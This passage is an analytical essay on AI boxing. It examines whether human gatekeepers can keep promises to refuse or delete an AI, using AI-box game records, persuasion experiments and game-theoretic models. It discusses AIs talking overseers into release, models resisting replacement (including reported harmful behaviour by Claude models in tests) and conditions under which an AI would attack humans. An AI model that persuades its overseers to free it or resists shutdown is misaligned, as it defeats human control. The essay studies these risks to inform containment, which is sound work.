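The confident gatekeeper in the earlier examples put his chance of giving in at half a per cent, but gatekeepers in the best-known AI-box games gave in about half the time.

Yudkowsky won both of his 2002 games, in which the gatekeepers would have received $10 and $20 for holding out. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

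Tuxedage lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. That September, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* reported two wins, one of them as the gatekeeper. By the end of the year he had won two more games and lost two more, and he gave his record as three wins and three losses. He seems to have counted only the games in which he played the AI, since the totals match only if his win as the gatekeeper is left out.

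The two men won release in six of their 11 games, but they are the two most successful AI players, so their games are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Tuxedage wrote in September that many people had played and that he knew of no other winners, though he later added a link to one more. Most gatekeepers who faced other AI players apparently kept the AI in.

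That gives limited reassurance to a laboratory, which needs a promise that holds against something more persuasive than the average forum member. The laboratory would also have to see a gatekeeper hold out in 299 games in a row to be 95% confident that his chance of giving in is below 1%, and the result would apply only to opponents like the ones he had faced.

### What the gatekeepers said afterwards

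The man who lost the first of Yudkowsky's high-stakes games blamed his own indifference to the money, which he had adopted deliberately because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky won. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a real motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that winning had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two games.

Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes games, which fits this theory. But if the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, he would still have won both low-stakes games three times in ten. The gatekeepers also differed in other ways. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated AI boxing and couldn't imagine being persuaded, but he thought the later challengers were mostly curious.

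If the loser was right, a gatekeeper guarding a real AI should do better than any of these players, because he has a far stronger reason to refuse. But the harm from a real release is a prediction, which the AI can dispute. A player who has staked $5,000 knows he will lose it if he opens the box, and no argument about the AI's character will change that.

SoundLogic released the AI in his game with Tuxedage. When people first asked whether he stood by the decision, he wasn't completely sure, and said he would be more interested in how he felt in a week or so. After more thought, he disowned it. He didn't consider it a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while, and he suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase".

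If other gatekeepers go through such phases, handing the key to someone else helps only if the delay this creates lasts longer than the phase. The AI would also have to stay silent during the delay, or it could start another phase.

Even gatekeepers who hold out may find it hard. The man who beat Tuxedage in January 2013 had expected a battle of wits for bragging rights. He wrote that the game had wrecked him emotionally and that he didn't expect to play gatekeeper again soon. He had known about the weakness Tuxedage targeted but hadn't prepared because he never thought it would matter. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, who lost to her housemate, didn't bother to prepare either. A laboratory that needs someone to refuse every day for years would have to worry about the emotional strain even if that person never gave in.

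Many people still think refusing is easy. One commenter on Tuxedage's post couldn't understand how people kept letting the AI out. "It's not that hard to say no!" he wrote, and he offered $300 to any experienced AI player who could beat him, plus $300 to charity. Another commenter replied that not understanding how it happens may be a good predictor of losing. A third complained that there were too many would-be gatekeepers and too few AI players.

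### What the games can't settle

The players' secrecy makes all of these results hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper's resolve failed or he decided that losing was worth $10. Yudkowsky defended the secrecy on the ground that outsiders who knew what had persuaded a gatekeeper would tell themselves it wouldn't have worked on them.

One commenter told Tuxedage that he was probably lying because he thought it important to convince people that gatekeepers fail. Another forum member read the log of the game with SoundLogic and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. That makes a bribe less likely, but others still can't judge how strong the arguments were. Tuxedage said he would publish the log only for an absurd sum, and one reader suspected that the arguments would look weak in retrospect.

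The players also chose to take part. After his win, Tuxedage raised his price to $300 a game, plus $450 if he won, because so many people wanted to play him. However strong their willpower, people who pay to hear an AI's arguments are not much like a gatekeeper who has resolved to ignore them.

A commenter, citing an "extremely fallible memory", recalled a series of games in which every gatekeeper from outside the forum let the AI out except one. She was a fundamentalist Christian who thought the whole field of artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss release beyond a certain point. The story is too unreliable to support a conclusion, but she is the kind of exception one would expect if Holton is right that people keep resolutions by declining to reopen the question.

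### Vowing to destroy and then waiting

The 2013 variant, in which the gatekeeper has told his friends he will destroy the AI at once, produced a different kind of failure. In the *AI box* thread, people posted opening lines for the AI, and one participant answered a great many of them as the gatekeeper, nearly always ending with "AI DESTROYED". At one point, however, he counted two AIs he hadn't killed, though he hadn't released them either.

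The gatekeeper always kept his promise to refuse, but he twice broke the promise he had supposedly made to his friends, both times by waiting. Under one line, he wrote that he seemed not to have destroyed the AI yet and that this was embarrassing.

He felt obliged to read each opening line and give it at least some chance of changing his mind about destroying the AI immediately, but he was content for the chance of releasing it to stay at zero. Another participant similarly said that the right opening line would probably persuade them to let the AI send a second sentence, but they would not type a reply, because replying seemed to open a risky channel.

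The second line of defence was weaker than it looked. The gatekeeper had started by vowing to destroy every AI on sight. Later in the same discussion, somebody asked what he would do if many AIs independently gave him the same warning. He answered that he would probably restore the first one from a backup and let it out, but only after hearing what the others had to say.

Forum readers could vote comments up or down, and they encouraged the gatekeeper to say more than "AI DESTROYED". A participant who had been destroying AIs reported that replies with only those two words all lost votes, while replies with an explanation gained them, and better explanations gained more. So the gatekeeper had a reason to read each line carefully and think about it, which his promise was supposed to prevent.

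The participants knew that there was no real AI and that no money was at stake. A gatekeeper who immediately destroyed the AI after every line would also have ended a conversation he was enjoying. One participant predicted that curiosity would be his undoing in this variant, and that he would be more likely to indulge it when the stakes were low than when they were very high. The thread shows how people break their resolutions when they have nothing to lose, but experiments are needed to find out whether they would also hesitate with a real AI.

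### Switching off a machine that objects

Christoph Bartneck and three colleagues measured how long people hesitated before switching off a robot they had played a game with (*Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do!*, 2007). The robot was either clever or stupid at the game, and either agreeable or disagreeable. People hesitated about three times as long over the clever, agreeable robot as over the stupid, disagreeable one.

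In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues had 85 people work with a small humanoid robot that behaved either sociably or like a plain machine (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*). The experimenters then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. Of the 43 who heard the robot object, 13 left it on.

People liked the sociable robot more, but they hesitated longest when the machine-like one objected. Horstmann and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggested that the objection clashed with the impression people had already formed of the robot. If so, a gatekeeper may not be much safer with an AI that has always seemed cold and businesslike, because he will be less prepared for it to plead.

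Thirteen of the 43 participants, about 30%, left the robot running, which is a lot given that they had only just met it. But they had made no promise, they were free to switch it off or leave it on, and nothing bad would happen if they left it on. A gatekeeper who has vowed to delete an AI has a reason to act, and someone probably expects him to.

People under instructions behave quite differently. Bartneck and Jun Hu's *Exploring the abuse of robots* (2008) describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot on the experimenter's orders. Some felt sorry for the robot, but all of them went to the highest voltage when the experimenter urged them on. Milgram's own participants, who thought they were shocking a person, often refused. A laboratory that wants a deletion carried out might therefore do better to have a supervisor in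 the room than to look for a gatekeeper without pity. But if the supervisor has been talking to the AI, it could persuade the supervisor to order the gatekeeper to spare it.

How a machine shuts down also affects how people feel about it. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants turned off a robotic arm that either suddenly went limp or slowly folded itself up. Most who saw it go limp described something like a death, while most who saw it fold described it as going to sleep. Deleting a program has no visible ending unless someone designs one, so a laboratory can at least avoid making the command feel like killing something.

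Delay matters more with a chatbot than with these robots. A person who reads four words a second and hesitates for ten seconds reads another 40 words, more than many of the opening lines in the 2013 thread contain. The hesitation does less damage if the screen goes blank as soon as he begins to type the command, or if the AI can't send anything more until he answers.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

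A user who tells a chatbot that he is leaving is announcing a very small resolution to a system that may be built to keep him there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examines what happens after such announcements.

They began by testing six companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The language model GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They read 200 replies from each app and found emotional manipulation in roughly two out of five replies overall.

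A program played the user in this part of the work, so it measured the apps, not human resolve. De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who received either a neutral or a manipulative reply to their goodbye. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves.

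A gatekeeper might take his irritation with the AI as a sign that he is holding firm, but if he stays to tell it how outrageous it is, he is still talking to it.

The factor of 14 is less impressive than it sounds. It multiplies a small number, since people who get a neutral goodbye mostly just leave, and nobody in the experiment had much reason to hurry. The manipulation also made people more inclined to give up the app altogether. They left later but didn't change their minds about leaving, much as the gatekeeper in the thread spared his two AIs without wanting to free them.

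### How persuasive are current systems?

The strongest evidence about persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

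The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They later had about eight more hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AIs were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

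| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

No individual human did better than the average AI. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

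It is harder to talk a gatekeeper out of a promise than to change someone's opinion about public policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants hadn't resolved to keep their views, and they lost nothing by changing them. An average shift of 13 points also doesn't measure how many people would do something they had sworn not to do. But the experiments do undermine a gatekeeper's inference that an AI couldn't talk him round because no person ever has. His experience is only with people, most of whom weren't debating champions.

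The fourth experiment measured a small action. People who had earned a £1 bonus talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser, whose firm used to collect for Save the Children, and could then give any part of the bonus to that charity. The average gift was 6.6 pence higher than a control group's after talking to a fundraiser and 21.3 pence higher after talking to the AI. But giving away part of a pound is easy to justify, and few people have promised themselves never to do it.

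People were also poor judges of whether their partner was telling the truth. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the person felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, let several leading models lie and had them argue either for or against conspiracy theories. The models substantially shifted average belief in both directions. Participants whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than the others did, and came away trusting AI more. A gatekeeper's feeling that the AI has been unusually open with him is therefore weak evidence that it has been.

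Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the damage. A laboratory could therefore require the gatekeeper to talk to a well-informed colleague before acting.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write at their pace and length, about 55 words every minute and a half. It normally answered in under a second, with about 294 words. A box that slows the AI down and shortens its messages would therefore remove some of its persuasive power, but would also make it less useful. The AI could still do harm, because the slowed version was as persuasive as the best humans in the study.

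The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

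So most of the effect of one conversation with an AI is gone within a year, just as SoundLogic's willingness to release the AI was gone after some reflection. A long enough wait between the gatekeeper's decision and the opening of the box should catch many mistakes. These figures don't show how long the wait should be, because the researchers didn't measure what was left after a day or a week. They also studied people who had moved on to other things, and the effect may never fade for a gatekeeper who goes back to the AI every morning.

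Repeated contact can help the gatekeeper if he finds out that the AI has misled him. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that AIs were better than paid humans at persuading people, even when the aim was to deceive them, but that people followed the AI's advice less often over repeated interactions, as they discovered it was unreliable. The gatekeeper can learn this way from small claims he can check, but not from the claim that the AI is safe to release, because he finds out whether that is true only by releasing it. An AI that understood this would therefore take care to be accurate about everything else.

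### Does being warned help?

Gatekeepers know they are talking to an AI, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell their participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine. But the researchers cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, so this knowledge may protect a gatekeeper less than he assumes.

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people are warned that somebody intends to persuade them. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the results of many such experiments in *Forewarned and forearmed?* (2003). Warned people generally resisted the message better when it came. But some of them, especially on topics they cared little about, shifted towards the other side before hearing it, apparently so that they wouldn't look gullible later. A gatekeeper who declares beforehand that any superintelligence could persuade him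 may be doing something similar, because the declaration gives him an excuse that would make giving in less embarrassing.

Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people a weak version of an argument together with a rebuttal. The psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that this could build resistance to the argument, as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. In *A meta-analysis of research on inoculation theory*, John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) found that people who had this treatment resisted later persuasion better than people who had none. The average difference was a little under half a standard deviation, which is useful but would leave many people persuadable.

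It is hard to prepare a gatekeeper for arguments nobody has thought of. The *AI box* thread warns readers not to assume that avoiding the particular appeals on its list will keep them safe. A gatekeeper who has rehearsed 50 arguments may feel safe and be less cautious about the 51st. General knowledge of the issue under discussion seems to help a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew the issue fairly well and 7.0 among people who knew less.

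The closest thing to a test of the promise itself is an experiment that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard published in 1955. Students had to match the lengths of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. Some first wrote down and signed their own judgement, knowing that the experimenter would collect the sheet. They went along with the group much less often than students who had written nothing. Students who wrote their answer on an erasable pad and wiped it clean before anybody saw it also conformed less than those who had written nothing.

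This supports Finney's proposal that gatekeepers should explain themselves in public before the game, and suggests that a private note might help too. It also fits the advice to decide before the AI speaks, because the students committed themselves before they heard the others. However, the students could see the lines and knew they were right, and the group gave them a wrong answer without any reasons. A gatekeeper has to hold to his signed statement while the AI explains what he failed to consider when he signed it.

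No experiment seems to have tested whether people who promise to refuse a request, or to end a conversation, keep that promise when a current AI tries to change their minds. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a different defence, in which a second language model oversees the conversation on the person's behalf. This model could repeat the warning when the gatekeeper needs it, whereas a promise depends on him remembering it. But the second model would also read the AI's messages, so the laboratory would have to ask how easily the AI could influence it.

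Researchers could test promises fairly cheaply by paying all the gatekeepers to hold out, having a randomly chosen half make a public promise first, and counting how many in each group give in. If a promise cut the rate from 50% to 30%, about 90 gatekeepers in each group would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is many more games than Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played between them, but less than 1% of the number of conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues arranged. The researchers would have to stop participants from discussing the arguments with later ones, and look after anyone who found the game as distressing as the gatekeeper of January 2013 did. They should also record how long each gatekeeper kept reading after resolving to stop, because counting only releases would have missed both of the AIs that survived in the 2013 thread.

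## Would an AI believe the promise, and would it care?

Even if the gatekeeper is certain to carry out his threat, it won't deter the AI unless the AI knows about it, believes it, and minds being deleted. In the 2013 variant, he announces his plan to his friends, and the AI may never hear of it. He could type the threat to the AI, but the AI couldn't tell from the words alone whether he was bluffing.

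A laboratory could give the AI better evidence by installing a script that deletes the AI if it argues for release. The AI would still have to find out whether the script was running, and it might get this wrong.

### If the AI can't see the commitment clearly

Models of commitment usually assume that one side acts first and the other sees exactly what it did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, dropped the assumption of perfect observation and found that even a slight chance of error in what the second side sees can remove the whole benefit of moving first.

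Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to switch the script on. Having it on lowers the laboratory's payoff by 1, because the script occasionally deletes a harmless AI. The other values are the same as in the earlier example of a gatekeeper who puts his chance of giving in at half a per cent.

| | AI complies | AI argues for release |
|---|---|---|
| Script on | Laboratory 9, AI 1 | Laboratory −1, AI 0 |
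| Script off | Laboratory 10, AI 1 | Laboratory 5, AI 2.8 |

If the AI can see the switch, the laboratory turns the script on. The AI complies, and the laboratory gets 9 instead of 5.

Now suppose the AI sees only a signal that is wrong one time in 100. If the AI were certain that the laboratory had turned the script on, it would dismiss any signal to the contrary as an error and comply. But then the laboratory could leave the script off and get 10. The AI can work this out, so it can't be certain that the script is on. If each side has to settle on one definite plan, the only equilibrium is for the laboratory to leave the script off and the AI to argue regardless of the signal. The laboratory then gets 5, the same as with no script, and this would be true even if the signal were wrong only one time in a million.

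van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding plans that involve chance. If the players may randomise, his game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the one with perfect observation when the error is small. In the example, the laboratory turns the script on all but about one time in 180. The AI complies when the signal is "on". When the signal is "off", it still complies about four times in five, because the signal is probably wrong. The script is in fact on in 64% of those cases, which is the threshold at which the threat of destruction begins to deter this AI. The laboratory averages 8.98, almost as much as if the AI could see the switch.

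The example has a third equilibrium, in which the laboratory hardly ever turns the script on and gains almost nothing from having it. To choose between such equilibria, van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories of how players settle on one, and the combination selected the equilibrium that favours the first mover.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran an experiment on the dispute with 120 economics students in Berlin. The first mover in their game gained by committing himself, provided the second mover saw the commitment and responded sensibly. Some second movers saw the first mover's choice directly, while others read a report of it that was randomly false 1% or 10% of the time. With 1% error, 13 of the 20 first movers committed themselves in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10% error, the number rose from 7 to 14 over the same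 rounds.

Commitment helped first movers because second movers believed the reports. In the games with errors, including a longer one with 22 more students, second movers who read that their partner had committed acted on the report in all but 16 of 212 cases.

A very capable AI might reason more like Bagwell's player than like these students. Morgan and Várdy, in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found a similar problem when the second mover has to give up a little of its payoff to look. An AI that was already sure of the answer wouldn't give up anything to check, so the laboratory could again leave the script off. Morgan and Várdy also found that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational. But commitment can keep its full value even with fully rational players, as it does in one equilibrium of the model in Pelosse's (2024) *Sequential Contests When the Precision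 of Observation Is Endogenous*, where the second mover can give up more of its payoff to get more precise information.

Small errors in the signal therefore probably don't make the script useless. In the example, the laboratory can still benefit from the script if the signal is wrong less than about 27% of the time. Above that, the script influences the AI too little to outweigh its downsides.

A boxed AI may well be above that level. It sees only what the laboratory shows it, and the laboratory has the same reason to say the script is on whether or not it is. Forethought's research note *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* gives several reasons why AIs might distrust what people tell them. Developers choose what models learn from and routinely test them in invented situations, and no law forbids defrauding an AI. If the AI can't verify the threat, it has to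 judge the threat by what it knows of the people making it.

### What developers have done with their own promises

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the AI company Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The original policy said the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

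Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced a binary trigger with more flexible responses, which a board member contrasted with "tying [ourselves] to the mast." An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead."

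Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) binds the company less tightly than the ropes bound Ulysses, because Anthropic can rewrite it. Its changelog listed nine versions by 8 July 2026, four of them later than the February rewrite. Publishing a change is more honest than quietly ignoring the old rule, and a company should revise a policy when it learns something. But an AI facing a threat made under such a policy would have to wonder whether the policy would still be in force when the threat was due to be carried out.

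OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Haggstrom recalls in *On model weight preservation* that public outcry soon led the company to bring the model back. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026. The company had not promised in August to keep the model withdrawn, so restoring it broke no promise, but the episode shows that a company may reverse even a modest withdrawal when its customers object.

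A laboratory may also hesitate to destroy an AI because of what it has already spent on it. Suppose a new model fails its safety tests. The laboratory could refuse to release it but keep the base model, the earlier version it was built from, for further training. That might be sensible, since a fault in the finished model needn't make the base model worthless. But an AI threatened with deletion could reasonably expect a laboratory to be reluctant to discard something so expensive to build.

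Anthropic changed course under pressure from rivals, and OpenAI did so under pressure from users. Neither case shows an AI persuading a company to abandon a promise. GPT-4o comes closer, because its users had become attached to it by talking to it, but it was the users who demanded its return. The cases are relevant to whether an AI should believe a threat, but they are poor evidence of how well a gatekeeper would resist the AI's arguments.

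Developers have kept other promises. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to interview each released model before retiring it and to preserve its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic went beyond these promises by keeping the model available to paying users and, after it expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, giving it a place to publish essays.

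However, Anthropic called preserving weights "small and low-cost". It has kept this promise so far, but it dropped a more demanding one when competitors made it even harder to keep. A threat to delete a valuable AI is more like the promise Anthropic dropped.

An outside authority can make a company delete a model it would rather keep. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, required Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. The companies couldn't cancel these orders by changing their policies, and disobeying an FTC order risks heavy fines.

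The orders dealt with misuse of data, not with an AI's attempts to escape, but a laboratory could borrow the arrangement by giving a regulator the power to order a deletion when the AI argues for release. The regulator would have less money invested in the machine and no rival laboratory to worry about. It would have trouble verifying the deletion, though, because it can't easily prove that nobody has kept a copy.

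### Deleting an AI that has copies

A gatekeeper who types "AI DESTROYED" might be ending one conversation, erasing one running copy, or erasing every copy in existence. It isn't obvious which of these an AI would mind. Forethought notes that the relevant individual could be the weights, an instance with a particular prompt, or a larger system of many instances. An AI that valued only the present conversation would lose everything when the gatekeeper ended it, while one that identified with its weights might lose very little.

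An AI may value its own survival only as a means to some goal. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. Such a decision-maker could lose some copies and still pursue its goals.

Suppose 100 copies each talk to a different gatekeeper, and each has a 0.5% chance of being released before its gatekeeper deletes it. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is about 39%. Each gatekeeper sees a small risk and punishes the attempt as promised, but the threat doesn't deter the copies, because any copy that gets out can pursue their shared goal.

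The laboratory could threaten to delete all 100 systems if any one of them argued. That would be a far worse punishment for the AI, but the AI would have more reason to doubt the threat, because the laboratory would lose 100 working systems over a single conversation.

A copy in storage also weakens the threat. In the earlier example, destruction was worth 0 to the AI and life in the box was worth 1. Suppose a stored copy is worth 0.5 to it, because somebody may run the copy again one day. To deter the AI, the gatekeeper must then delete it after more than 78% of attempts, instead of 64%. If storage is as good to the AI as life in the box, even certain deletion won't deter it.

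Anthropic's commitment therefore limits what the company could threaten. It covers every model the company has released and, from the date of the commitment, every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic made no exception for models that misbehave, so threatening to erase one of them completely would contradict its public promise. It could still threaten to stop running the model. The commitment also may not cover a prototype that has never left a test box, the kind of AI a gatekeeper is most likely to meet.

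Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that the time limit on Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights may make a model's fate depend on the company's. He suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic ceases to exist. This would make the promise more believable and a threat to erase the weights less believable.

Haggstrom thinks Anthropic shouldn't have made the commitment, because he finds it plausible that keeping it would become too dangerous. He imagines the company discovering that a model it released months earlier has extremely dangerous abilities. If Anthropic keeps the weights, somebody may steal them, or the model or a related one may get them out. He thinks the company should break its promise if that danger is severe enough.

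A commenter on *On model weight preservation* replied that the company could keep dangerous weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep smallpox. That would reduce the risk of theft, but people can be careless even with isolated material.

The laboratory could also promise to keep the weights of any AI that complies and erase those of any that argues for release. This would pair the threat with a promise to spare those that comply, which Schelling thought a threat needs. But the laboratory might earn less goodwill than it would by preserving every model, and it would need a fair way to decide which models had complied.

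### When threats provoke

Anthropic has tested how its models respond when they face replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred to use ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes resorted to seriously harmful behaviour. Some other Claude models have also acted against their developers' wishes when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it.

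Other models seemed to mind less. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement in an interview, and Claude Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with its own. Anthropic cautions that context, a model's trust in the company, and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias such answers. A model that accepts retirement in an interview may also try to prevent it when it has the means.

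The tests support the objection that a threat can provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. But these models faced replacement whatever they did, like the AI in the 2013 variant. If a gatekeeper threatens to delete an AI only if it argues, the AI can avoid deletion by not arguing, so the tests are weaker evidence about that kind of threat.

How safe compliance seems to the AI depends on what else it expects. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the laboratory will soon delete it to make room for a newer model, however well it behaves, compliance is worth only 0.1 to it. To deter it, the gatekeeper must then destroy it after more than 95% of its attempts. If it is certain of deletion, it has nothing to lose by arguing.

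Salib and Goldstein build their case on a similar point. They model humans and AIs as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. Further punishments can't change this, because the AI already expects to be shut down if the humans get their way.

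One response is to promise not to delete AIs. Salib and Goldstein consider a legal right of this kind, under which humans still make the AI work for them but treat it better. In their example, if the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. Both prefer this outcome, since the AI would get 1,000 by fighting and the humans would get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone.

But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. They would then have less than 2,999 left, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it would attack. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it and can change the law later. If they expect AIs to become more powerful, they have another reason to break the promise early.

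Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI might trade medical research for computing power, for example. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides would gain from it. Over many exchanges, continued trade could become worth more than a successful attack. The AI would also own things that a court could take away, so the threat of a penalty would have some force.

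The same reasoning favours treating a boxed AI well, because a smaller threat is enough to deter an AI that has more to lose. But contracts are hard to combine with boxing. A boxed AI could reach a court only through the people it wanted to sue, and any property the laboratory gave it to manage would also give it a way to affect the outside world.

Salib and Goldstein's model also concerns AIs strong enough to have some chance against humanity, whereas a working box is supposed to keep an AI from attacking anyone. They chose the payoffs to represent a prisoner's dilemma and acknowledge that other assumptions could give different results. So their argument is more persuasive about the world after release than about the gatekeeper's conversation. But it explains why an AI that expects to be shut down anyway might ignore the gatekeeper.

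Haggstrom objects to appeasing AIs at all. He argues that if people adopt a policy because the opposite policy might annoy an AI into doing something dangerous, they should never have built and deployed that AI. He may be right, but this doesn't help the gatekeeper much, because the AI already exists and the gatekeeper still has to decide whether to threaten it.

### Saying something an AI can believe

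When researchers stage a threat to see how a model reacts, they may make real threats harder to believe. If models met 99 staged threats for every real one and couldn't tell them apart, they should give any threat a 1% chance of being real. Such doubt might keep some threats from provoking a model, but it would also keep threats from deterring one. It would undermine an honest promise to spare the AI as well.

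Forethought's draft, which develops an idea of Lukas Finnveden's, is meant to preserve a way of speaking to AIs that they can trust. A company would reserve a pair of markers and promise never to lie deliberately to a model in the text between them. Only designated administrators could authorise the markers, and software would remove them from everyone else's messages. The company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report each quarter.

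The draft allows exceptions. The company may keep internet text that contains the markers alongside false statements, because removing it would give models a misleading picture of how people discuss the policy. The company may also test some models that must withstand any input by putting false statements between the markers, but only after training them not to trust the markers.

Outside the markers, researchers could still invent situations, within limits. The company would try to make sure its models knew the policy and thought of it when somebody offered them a deal. If it created a version that didn't know the policy, it would promise not to deceive that version with false offers of cooperation. It would also save the weights of the models it deployed, along with the context of experiments that deceived them, so it could compensate the models later if that made sense.

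A model might still suspect that the policy was made up. Forethought therefore wants companies to adopt one early, so that public discussion of it creates a record that would be hard to fake. It also wants companies to include records of their own violations in the training data. The public record can also hurt a company's credibility, because a model that learned about the honesty policy from the internet would probably also learn what happened to the pledge to pause.

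A gatekeeper could put his threat between the markers, but this would show only that he meant it when he wrote it. He might change his mind after the AI argued with him. If he already expected that he would rather talk to the AI than delete it, he couldn't honestly make the threat.

The markers would be more useful for facts. If a laboratory only ever said that the deletion script was on when it really was on, it could bring the AI's error well below the 27% at which the script stopped being worthwhile. The AI would have to trust the laboratory's honesty about whether the script was on, but not anybody's resolve.

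### A promise that deters nothing

A gatekeeper's promise to delete the AI if it argues can deter the AI and restrain the gatekeeper. The AI's ignorance, disbelief or indifference affects only the deterrence. If the gatekeeper made the promise to his director, it may still restrain him even if the AI never hears of it or thinks he is bluffing.

The gatekeeper might even prefer not to tell the AI about his threat to delete it. An AI that doesn't know about the threat can't take offence at it or prepare an argument against it. But he would then delete AIs that would have stayed quiet if they had known about the threat.

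Whether a secret promise to delete the AI is worthwhile depends on how much the gatekeeper distrusts himself. On the earlier figures, the promise saves him 40 if he has a 5% chance of giving in. If the chance is only 0.5%, he loses 5 each time he keeps the promise, without deterring the AI.

A gatekeeper who secretly promises to refuse an AI's release gives up less than one who promises to destroy it, because he can keep his promise without losing the machine. If he announces the promise, he is probably less likely to provoke the AI than if he threatens to delete it, because refusal takes away nothing it already has. But an AI that learns it can never earn its release loses a reason to be patient.

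Preserving an AI's weights weakens a threat to delete it, but can also make the promise to delete it easier to keep. A gatekeeper may hesitate because the AI was expensive or might have a mind, and he has less reason to if somebody else holds a copy. But he should not be able to restore that copy himself.

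## What do containment designs assume about human resolve?

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines methods of controlling an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. It concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

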